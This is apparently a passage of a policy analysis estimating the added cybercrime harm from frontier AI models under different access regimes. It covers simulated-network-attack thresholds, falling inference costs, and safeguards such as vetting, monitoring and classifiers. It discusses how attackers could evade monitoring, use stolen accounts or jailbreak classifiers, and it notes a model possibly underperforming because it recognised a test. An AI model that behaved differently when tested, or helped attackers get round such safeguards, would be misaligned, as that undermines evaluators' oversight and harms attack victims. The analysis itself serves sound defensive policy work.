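| Attacks using unknown flaws or a victim's suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $0.01 billion |
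| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | Under $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

They compared the $67.9 billion with $1 billion, a level of damage that California and New York use in defining catastrophic risk from AI. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 divided by 67.9). They estimate that safety filters on a public service would reduce the added harm only to $39.3 billion, and that releasing the weights would double it to $135.8 billion. Only trusted access and internal use would bring it below $1 billion.

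The exposure factor for trusted access rises from tier to tier because an unskilled criminal would rarely pass the vetting, whereas a state could pose as a legitimate customer. As a result, ransomware and data theft at large firms account for about half of the added harm under trusted access, compared with about a quarter under public access.

### How far to trust the estimate

Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors without measuring any safeguards, so the $0.32 billion figure is not evidence that trusted access works. They present the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would need to find out how often false identities pass the vetting, how often users evade monitoring and how easily thieves can take over accounts.

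The comparison with the legal limit is also loose. California's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The method counts one attack that does $1 billion of damage the same as 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each, but a society might reasonably worry more about the single attack, as the Dutch regulators do about large nuclear accidents.

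The baseline is no more reliable. Anterola and colleagues adjusted the attempts, success rates and losses for the ten types of attack until they added up to $500 billion, so the division between low-skill and sophisticated crime is their assumption. Every result also rises or falls with the total. The added harm under public access is $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

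About 73% of the added harm comes from the two lowest tiers, where the most advanced abilities matter least. Even for a model that could never complete a long network attack on its own, the estimate would be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the limit. The calculation therefore barely distinguishes between the models that developers have restricted and the weaker ones they release to everyone.

The calculation also leaves out defensive uses, although companies can use the same model to filter phishing emails and repair flaws. If defensive use cancelled half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues regard this as proof that their conclusion about public access doesn't depend on low-skill crime.

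But nearly all of that remainder depends on one probability. They assumed that 60% of the extra attacks on large firms would succeed, because Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack in six of 10 attempts. When they instead multiplied estimated probabilities for each stage of such an attack, they got 8.4%, which reduces the $18.25 billion to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime also costs $100 billion rather than $500 billion, the result falls to about $0.55 billion, which is below the limit. The conclusion holds under any two of these changes but not all three.

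The estimate could also be much too low, because it counts only extra attempts. Existing criminals would presumably use the model as well. If their success rates in the three lowest tiers rose to the levels assumed for the extra attempts, they would do another $96.5 billion of damage a year, more than the original estimate. Anterola and colleagues also acknowledge that if models can run attacks by themselves, the number of attempts may no longer depend on how many criminals there are.

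The dollar figure could be far too high or far too low, so it can't justify withholding a particular model. The calculation is more useful for showing which unknown numbers matter most. For instance, halving the uncertainty about how well vetting works would help a developer far more than a better estimate of the harm from attacks on whole nations.

### A threshold based on a simulated attack

Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer must add safeguards once a model completes AISI's 32-step simulated network attack from start to finish. The model would have a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the evaluators would fix the software and the number of attempts in advance. The authors don't derive this threshold from the dollar estimate, and they say it would still apply if the estimate changed. It is the lowest of several proposed levels. Higher ones would cover finding unknown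 flaws and breaking into well-defended systems, and any company could adopt stricter thresholds.

AISI's simulation, The Last Ones, is a network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder. The model starts without any passwords and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model already has a connection to the undefended network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

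The completion rates below combine the figures used by Anterola and colleagues with those in AISI's own reports. The average number of steps for Mythos Preview comes from AISI's first test of it.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10, all limited to 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15, only 5 with the full budget |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10, only 5 with the full budget |
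| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 in April 2026, 3 of 10 in May |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 in April 2026, 6 of 10 in May |

The two counts for GPT-5.5 come from different AISI reports. At the end of April, AISI reported two completions in 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and the calculation by Anterola and colleagues both use that figure. In May, AISI reported three in 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have tested a different version, because The Decoder's caption for the May chart says "GPT-5.5-Cyber", though AISI's own text mentions only GPT-5.5. The extra success could also be due to chance, since there were only 10 attempts.

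AISI does explain the change for Mythos Preview, saying it had received a newer version of the model. Chance alone could explain the rise from three completions to six, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed it. A developer that tests a model once and then keeps training it may therefore miss when the model crosses a threshold.

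Both models would have crossed the proposed threshold in April. At the time, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High under its own framework and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold because it had dropped that category from its policy in February. Anterola and colleagues cite this contrast as a reason for a common standard.

Anthropic had no threshold but chose the stricter release condition. It had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, whereas GPT-5.5 was generally available, as Willison (2026) pointed out when AISI published its results. Under the paper's assumptions, GPT-5.5 on a public service with safety filters would add about $33 billion of harm a year, roughly 100 times as much as Mythos Preview under trusted access. A common threshold would have obliged both companies to act, but it wouldn't have determined how far either should restrict its model.

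### What an attempt costs

AISI doesn't appear to have published the cost of an attempt on this simulation, so any figure is an estimate. At $0.20 per million tokens, the rate implied by AISI's tests of 2025 models, 100 million tokens cost $20. At $30 per million, the rate implied by the *Ransomware 3.0* prototype, they cost $3,000. With six completions in 10 attempts, Mythos Preview's expected cost per success would be $33 to $5,000. With two in 10, GPT-5.5's would be $100 to $15,000.

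In the hypothetical population, the 90 attackers with $50,000 could afford a success at either end of these ranges, while the 900 with $1,000 could afford one only near the lower end. The price of tokens therefore determines whether 100 or 1,000 people can use the ability that the threshold is meant to detect, but under the proposal, developers wouldn't have to report that price.

Fixing the token budget makes results comparable between companies and stops a developer from getting a low score by ending attempts early. Anterola and colleagues note that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

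But attackers can use more than 100 million tokens. At the lower price, a billion tokens would cost $200, so a model that failed every official attempt might still succeed for someone with a modest budget.

### The rule for lucky runs

Anterola and colleagues worry that a single lucky attempt could decide whether a model crosses the threshold. To prevent this, they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way of calculating which true success rates are compatible with a given number of successes. The model crosses the threshold only if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

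This doesn't guard against one lucky run. A model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed, so a single success is enough to rule out zero. For one success in n attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

lower end = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This gives 0.25% for one success in 10 attempts and 0.025% for one in 100. With one success, the result stays above zero however many attempts the evaluators make, so the rule means the same as "at least one completion" and doesn't need the interval.

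However, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Fixing the number in advance prevents evaluators from stopping when the results suit them. But the proposal doesn't specify the number, so a developer hoping for a low result could commit to five attempts.

To guard against luck, a rule would have to require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. With 10 attempts, two successes put the lower end at 2.5% and three put it at 6.7%. A model would therefore need two successes to cross the threshold if the required rate were 1%, and three if it were 5%. Under the 5% rule, GPT-5.5 would cross the threshold according to AISI's May count but not its April count. Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly to avoid defending a particular percentage.

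It isn't clear that a developer should want this protection. A single unaided completion of all 32 steps shows that the model can do it, and an attacker who can afford to keep trying will probably get the same result eventually. "Any completion" is a sensible rule for testing whether something is possible, provided the evaluators check that the simulation worked properly.

The more dangerous mistake is to clear a model that can succeed. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 10 attempts in a row about 60% of the time. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to 26%. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which each had only five attempts with the full budget, the rate could be as high as 45%.

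To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time, a developer would have to run 59 attempts and see them all fail. Those attempts would cost about $1,200 at $20 each, or $177,000 at $3,000 each. A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards can afford either sum, so the rule could require that many attempts before treating a model as below the threshold.

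### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same method to biological attacks, with harm measured in casualties. They can check their assumptions about cyberattacks against crime reports, known breaches and simulations, but they can't observe any of the formula's three quantities for biological attacks. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the number per year is effectively zero, nobody has measured the success rate of a complete attack, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of past attacks that could prove the estimates wrong.

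Whether a model exceeds a limit on expected harm can depend entirely on a guess about how many people will attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, and a success would kill a million people. With one attempt a year, the model adds 100 expected deaths a year. With one attempt a century, it adds one. If the limit were 50 expected deaths a year, the model would be above it in the first case and below it in the second.

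The available tests don't supply the success rate either. Most cover planning and laboratory problem-solving, and the evidence is thinnest for preparing and delivering a weapon. Anterola and colleagues consider Anthropic's trials the closest to covering a whole attack, but outsiders can't repeat them. In these trials, participants' written plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold level Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results were reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have performed worse because it recognised the test.

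Anterola and colleagues describe what a future threshold might look like rather than setting a number. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and how uncertain they are, and a computer would combine the estimates in many simulated scenarios. The model might cross the threshold if, in at least a tenth of the scenarios, it doubled the chance that a complete attack succeeds. The gains would have to come mainly from obtaining materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it, so better advice on planning couldn't trigger the threshold by itself.

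The restriction to those stages is sensible, but doubling is a poor measure of danger unless evaluators know the original chance of success, as in the earlier example of two biological attackers. Koessler and colleagues insist on measuring absolute increases, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A threshold based on doubling would therefore also have to specify the attacker's resources.

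Koessler and colleagues advise leaving a larger margin of safety where the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. For biology, a developer could do this by using warning levels for single stages, which don't require estimating how many people intend an attack.

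## How quickly cost and access barriers fall

A calculation of expected harm uses attackers' current costs. A developer that releases a model because misuse is expensive also has to estimate how long misuse will stay expensive and how soon attackers could get an equivalent model elsewhere.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a program to classify pictures with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to hardware that does more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation for the same result. More people can then afford to train a model that performs at a given level, which they call the access effect, and anyone who spends the same amount as before gets a better model, which they call the performance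 effect.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, even if computing gets no cheaper, a company with $10 million could train an equivalent model after about 1.3 years, and a group with $100,000 could do so after about 3.9 years. The original developer benefits too. If it spends another $100 million a year later, it could train a model that would have cost $600 million the year before. By the time the smaller company has the first ability, the original developer may have built a model with a more dangerous one.

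Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest investors will usually discover dangerous abilities first, but that keeping their models private won't stop others from reaching the same abilities later. The leaders' advantage may shrink where extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Some harmful tasks may be similar. If messages written with an old model already convince most people who read them, that model is nearly as dangerous for fraud as the latest one.

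This account assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits from new methods at the same time, and that people use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is quite true. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their discoveries secret, which widens the gap between them and everyone else, while releasing a model's weights closes it at once. The third assumption matters most for misuse, because few attackers will train a model. An attacker with $5,000 only has to wait until a company with a far larger budget trains an equivalent model and publishes the weights, or sells access without adequate safeguards.

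### Expensive inference as a temporary barrier

A developer pays for training once. Since late 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models do far more computation on each task (inference), which the user pays for. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if good results take a lot of inference, users with more money get better ones. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights avoids the training cost but still has to pay to run the model, so Ord expected open weights to become less useful and less dangerous if inference kept growing. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes a weaker claim in its abstract, that the importance of open weights would fall "somewhat".

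The same change weakens thresholds based on training compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, using ten times as much compute for inference improves performance about as much as using five times as much for training. A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but if a user spent 10,000 times as much compute on inference, it could perform like a model trained with roughly 6 × 10^26. Ord notes that many methods of using extra inference stop improving well before that point, though developers were quickly finding ways to go further.

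In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht draws a reassuring conclusion about short-term misuse. Extortionists and similar groups would gladly use a cheap tool but seldom spend much on AI. If only a few large computing clusters can run the best models at full strength, these groups must buy access from companies that work hard to block misuse and that governments can regulate.

This protection is temporary, partly because developers can use expensive inference to train models that get the same results for less. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Before each move, the program ran its neural network thousands of times to search through possible continuations, which made it play much better than the network could without search. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search. This improved the network, which made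 the next search stronger still. If a language model can find a certain kind of vulnerability only after $10,000 of inference, its developer could similarly train a successor on the successful attempts, and the successor might need much less.

For many tasks, the cost barrier is low from the start. AISI's hacking attempts with 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked at the longest tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate. It estimates that models do these tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. At that rate, a job that takes an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour would cost about $120. Inference costs are more likely to stop attacks that a model can only just manage, because an attacker may need hundreds of attempts.

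Leicht worries about what legislators will do while inference is still expensive. Opponents of regulation could cite the high price as a reason to exempt open-source models from laws meant to deal with risks several years away, and Leicht doubts that legislatures would keep up as costs fell. He also worries about government monitoring. While only a few clusters can run the best models, governments can easily monitor those clusters to prevent misuse, and they may keep those powers after monitoring stops working. Either kind of law could outlast the conditions that justified it, so a law that depends on the price of inference should expire or tighten automatically when the price changes.

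### Why estimates of the price decline disagree

Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that could match the scores leading models had achieved on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the scores, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch was less sure they would last.

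The price per token can fall without making a task cheaper, because newer models often write much more before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell about five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They think their rates are lower than Epoch's partly because they counted tokens. They also studied a later period, which excludes any unusually fast early changes, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. They attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

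Newer models sometimes need fewer tokens to get the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) describes Epoch's comparison of models on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million. Running the test would be 8.6 times cheaper after eight months if the price per token stayed the same, or 2.9 times cheaper if it tripled.

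The rate also depends on how hard the task is. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. A dangerous ability that has just appeared in the best models probably resembles the highest band more than the lowest.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year. This cost rose even as the price of a fixed result fell, because the best available results took more computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of puzzles. A dangerous ability may therefore first appear at a price that few attackers can pay, and that price then falls.

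Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower rate. After allowing for rising quality, Zhu estimated that the price per token across the whole market fell by about 40% a year, or 1.67-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty interval of 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the last seven months of that period. The data can't establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. One of Zhu's series is compatible with anything from a 46% yearly fall to a fourfold yearly rise. The main reason for this uncertainty is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from the paper's first version.

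*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also reports that listed token prices fell fairly slowly, halving every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Prices for the most advanced class showed no clear trend, because models that reason at length cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

An attacker wants the cheapest model that can do a particular task, so estimates of the lowest cost of achieving a fixed result are more relevant than a market average. Zhu describes one such estimate by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI used the same figure in a headline in September 2026. Zhu's price data can't confirm or refute the estimate because they covered only 14 of the 87 models it is based on.

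Estimates still differ somewhat even when they all measure the cheapest price. Zhu found that the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by 37% a year for a moderate level and 57% for a higher one, or only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold. These figures don't account for the number of tokens used, and they cover a later period than most of the faster estimates. None of the estimates measures the price of an attack. The closest tests to hacking are those of programming, for which Gundlach and colleagues had only 19 models. A developer can reasonably use a tenfold fall as a middle case for a newly discovered ability, but should also consider much slower and faster rates.

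### The lag before an equivalent model is available

Even if a developer keeps its model expensive or private, rivals will eventually release something similar. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Once an equivalent model can be downloaded, the original developer's vetting no longer limits who can use the ability.

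Epoch AI also found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Longterm Wiki's copy of the analysis gives a lag of six to 12 months for a gaming card that costs under $2,500. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

Someone who owns such a card pays only for electricity, and no company can cut off their access or monitor what the model does. Time may limit the attacker more than money. If the card could process 1,000 tokens a second, one attempt with 50 million tokens would take about 14 hours, so the owner could make about 50 attempts a month. That rate is enough for many of the tasks Irregular priced, but too slow for a search that takes thousands of attempts.

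In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, examined over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given average score on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then divided historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images into text, sound and pictures, and measured the computation that small models would need to produce them. A single consumer device would be enough for most of the campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would provide more computation than even his upper estimates require.

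This shows that the computing is affordable, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, and that developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. The campaigns are also well short of catastrophic. Puri also found that ordinary business and research tasks, such as training a recommendation system, took more computation than the harmful campaigns, so a limit on computing low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

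The lag on a particular ability can also be longer than the average. Kimi K3, the open model that failed all 41 tests of running code on a target, was well behind the leading models on that step. Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag, because rivals can't train on its answers. A developer should therefore assume it may have only four to seven months, and test each new open model on the dangerous task itself to find out whether open models have caught up.

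### How long a cost barrier lasts

If the cost of a task falls by the same factor each year, the cost after t years is the present cost divided by that factor t times over. The barrier ends when the cost equals the attacker's budget, which gives:

years until affordable = log(present cost ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ log(yearly price factor)

The present cost should be the expected cost per success. If a task costs $1 million and an attacker has $10,000, the cost has to fall 100-fold before the attacker can afford it. How long that takes depends heavily on which estimate of the price decline is right.

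| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Time to fall from $1 million to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67-fold | Zhu, price per token across the market | 9.0 years |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper end | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | Emberson and Roodman, cheapest route to a result | 1.8 years |
| 50-fold | Within Epoch's range for the price per token | 1.2 years |

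Uncertainty about the attacker's budget matters less than uncertainty about how fast prices fall. If prices fall tenfold a year, an attacker with $100,000 instead of $10,000 can afford the task after one year instead of two. The slowest and fastest rates in the table, however, give dates almost eight years apart.

Better-funded attackers can afford a task sooner as its cost falls. In the hypothetical population of 1,000 attackers used to calculate expected harm, 10 have $1 million, 90 have $50,000 and 900 have $1,000. If a task costs $1 million today and its cost falls tenfold each year, the first 10 can afford it immediately, the next 90 after about 1.3 years and the other 900 after three years. A developer that waits to act until most attackers can afford the task will be too late to stop the 100 best funded.

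Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate how much warning an expensive test gives. If they spend $10,000 per success on a task, attackers with $100 may be able to afford the same success in two years, assuming costs fall tenfold each year. Evaluators who test only at the attackers' present budget get no warning.

### What can end the barrier sooner, or keep it up

A better method can suddenly cut attackers' costs, even without a new model or lower prices. In the Anthropic experiment on 15 open-source projects, agents that shared information used about a third as many tokens per vulnerability as agents working alone. If prices fall tenfold a year, they would take about six months to produce the same saving. A developer that watches only prices and model releases could miss such a change.

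The formula also has no term for stolen access, which removes the cost barrier entirely for the thief.

Physical costs work the other way, because equipment and materials don't get cheaper at the same rate as inference. Suppose an attack needs $1 million of inference and $200,000 of equipment. After two years of tenfold falls, the inference costs $10,000 but the attack still costs $210,000. An attacker with $10,000 can never afford it while the equipment stays at that price. For an attacker who can afford the equipment, the formula applies to what is left of the budget:

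years until affordable = log(inference cost ÷ (budget − physical cost)) ÷ log(yearly price factor)

An attacker with $250,000 has $50,000 left for inference, and the inference cost falls to that amount after about 1.3 years. Even then, the attacker may lack the skill to finish. So in biology, a developer can't use a forecast of token prices to predict when an attack will become feasible.

Prices don't fall smoothly either. Zhu found that half of the decline between January 2025 and July 2026 came in two months, when cheap and capable new models entered the market, while the prices of existing models hardly changed. A developer might check prices every month, see no change for half a year, and then find that a single release had made an attack several times cheaper. Prices could also stop falling for long periods if demand for tokens outgrows the supply of computing, a possibility that an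 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* examines. A developer can't count on such a shortage, since it might end within the life of the model.

### Withholding as a way to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Toner argues that withholding models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities but can't prevent it. She accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen. But she disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who conclude from this that governments should keep such models from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards.

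Toner's objection depends on what a policy is trying to control. A government that wants to follow the most advanced models can watch the few companies able to train them. But the ability to help a novice build a weapon is a fixed level of capability, and the computing power needed to reach it keeps falling. Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

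Toner would use the delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Infrastructure companies could repair their systems, and governments could screen DNA orders, improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as examples and notes that she isn't an expert in either field. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back a new model for a while, which she supports, or by predicting a dangerous ability earlier so preparation starts sooner. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, is an attempt to use such a delay.

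The buffer may be shorter than Toner assumed. She wrote that something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later, but Epoch puts the lag for models on such chips at under a year. Toner also concedes that the time may be too short or the preparations too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

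The main reply is that, for some harms, no one could prepare a defence in time. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In such a field, the leading companies' advantage doesn't protect the public. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, want governments to prepare early for capabilities of this kind, with measures like tighter control over access to computing, which could substantially delay their spread. For the most dangerous cases, Pilz and colleagues would consider moratoria on specific areas of research.

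Both sides want to delay dangerous abilities and use the time to prepare. They disagree about what to do if the delay ends before there is a defence. Toner's point about intrusive controls still applies when the harm is severe, since the controls would still have to reach ever smaller computers. But if an ability could kill millions of people, gaining a few extra years might justify controls that would be excessive for fraud or ordinary hacking. Toner's case is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can repair many of the flaws a model finds, than for biological weapons.

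Delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose an ability would add 100 expected deaths a year and withholding a model postpones its spread by seven months. Withholding the model then avoids about 58 expected deaths. If a defence takes three years to build and work starts when the developer announces the ability, withholding also cuts the public's exposure from 36 months to 29. Predicting the ability a year before the announcement, and starting work then, would cut the exposure by another 12 months, to 17, which is a bigger reduction than the seven months from withholding.

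These figures apply only if the developer's model is ahead of its rivals' models. If a rival will publish an equivalent next month, withholding the model delays attackers by one month. A developer can't know the rival's plans, but it can compare the rival's existing models with its own on the dangerous task.

### Building the decline into a threshold

A developer can turn a caveat like Meta's footnote on falling costs into a rule by requiring a safety margin. If the barrier has to last for a certain time, the present cost must be at least:

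attacker's budget × (yearly price factor)^(years the barrier must last)

For a model behind a paid interface, the cost barrier has to last until the next review, plus the time the developer needs to tighten access. Suppose reviews happen every six months, tightening takes three months and the attackers have $10,000. If the cost of the task falls tenfold a year, it must now be at least $56,000 per success. If it falls 50-fold a year, it must now be at least $188,000. Allowing for a threefold improvement in attackers' methods as well would raise the second figure to about $560,000.

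These margins are large compared with the prices that evaluators have found. Several of the hacking tasks in Irregular's and AISI's tests cost less than $1,000 per success, so they fail the rule even without a margin. The rule is more useful for tasks that seem too expensive for attackers. If prices fall 50-fold a year, a cost of $100,000 won't keep out an attacker with $10,000 for nine months.

The developer's choice of price factor matters because the cost of reaching the highest scores has fallen much faster than the average. Assuming a fast decline may lead the developer to restrict a model unnecessarily for a few months, while assuming a slow one may leave a dangerous model available after attackers can afford it. The second mistake is much worse if the harm would be catastrophic, which favours assuming a fast decline. For a moderate harm, where restriction also deprives many legitimate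 users, a middle rate makes more sense.

The same formula gives a latest date for review. If a task costs $1 million and attackers have $10,000, a 50-fold yearly fall in cost makes it affordable in about 14 months. If the developer needs three months to tighten access, it has to review its decision within 11 months. It should publish the date and the cost figure when it releases the model, so that outsiders can tell whether it has kept to them.

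Prices fall in steps, so the developer should repeat its tests not only on a set date but also when a much cheaper model comes out, when a rival publishes open weights of similar strength, or when someone reports a method that makes existing models more effective. Each time, it needs to measure the cost per success again rather than rely on a general price index, since the price of an average task may stay the same while the price of one attack falls sharply.

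A new test can justify looser restrictions as well as tighter ones. If attackers can now afford to use the developer's model, the developer may need to vet users. If an open model can now do the same harmful task just as cheaply, vetting protects much less. The developer should test the open model on the task itself, since general benchmarks may overstate what small models can do. Barriers in the physical world can also change, for instance if a supplier starts or stops screening orders.

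None of this works for open weights, where the cost barrier would have to last indefinitely. If the price of inference falls at any steady rate, the formula gives a date when the barrier ends. The price can therefore justify an open release only if defences will be ready by that date or another barrier, such as scarce materials, will still be in place.

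## Choosing between withholding, limited access and general release

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can add barriers to misuse by checking who its users are, monitoring what they do, limiting how much they use the model, charging more, or giving the public a weaker version. Each measure stops some attackers but hardly affects others.

### Barriers a developer can raise

An identity check deters people who don't want their name attached to what they are doing. It also lets the developer ban a person instead of an account. It won't stop someone with a clean record, a stolen account or a front company.

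Vetting goes further, because applicants also have to explain what they do and why they need the model. Most criminals can't give a convincing answer, but a state can usually arrange one. Vetting reveals more about an organisation than about the people who work there. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 200 member organisations after it expanded in June 2026. If 100 people at each one could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic was relying on 20,000 people not to misuse it. If one in 10,000 would, that is two people. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a report that unauthorised users had gained access to the model, but an aggregator's headline is weak evidence.

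Monitoring works best against attackers who need many attempts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models (the tier above its Opus models) for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1.7% success rate and a 10% risk of being caught after each failure had about a 15% chance of succeeding before being caught. With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, that chance rises to about 94% at the same risk of being caught. Monitoring therefore protects less as models improve, unless the developer can recognise an attack at the first attempt.

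The developer also has to be able to see how customers use the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some vetted security customers whose existing terms bar Anthropic from retaining their data can keep those terms for now. Anthropic can't search these customers' past requests for signs of an attack, so it relies more on its vetting.

A usage limit raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost about $20,000. With a limit of $500 a month per account, the same search would take more than three years with one account, or one month with 40. Most individuals would give up, but an organised group might not, unless identity checks made each account hard to get. The limit would also restrict legitimate security companies, which would reach it on their first day.

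Higher prices keep out attackers with little money, but they also keep out hospitals and volunteer programmers who can't afford to defend themselves. A developer can partly correct this by subsidising defenders. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, enough for about 5,000 searches like the one run on OpenBSD.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have relied on price to keep attackers out. In June it launched Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, charging $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs $8 and $40. The price of Anthropic's strongest hacking model fell by more than 60% in about seven months, while the model improved.

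A weaker public version restricts particular uses rather than particular people. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and send them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who simply asks for help with an attack therefore gets only the help that Opus 4.8 provides. The classifiers may not stop a skilled group that is willing to work at getting round them.

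Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every general method of getting round its safeguards. It aims to make any that remain slow and costly enough that it can detect them before attackers use them widely. The safeguards therefore work partly by raising attackers' costs. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a general method and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. If attackers are no better than those testers, 1,000 hours without success is still compatible with an average of one success every 330 hours or so. At $100 an hour, a success would cost about $33,000, which an organised criminal group could afford. Protection would then depend on how quickly Anthropic detected the method.

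### Three proposals for matching access to capability

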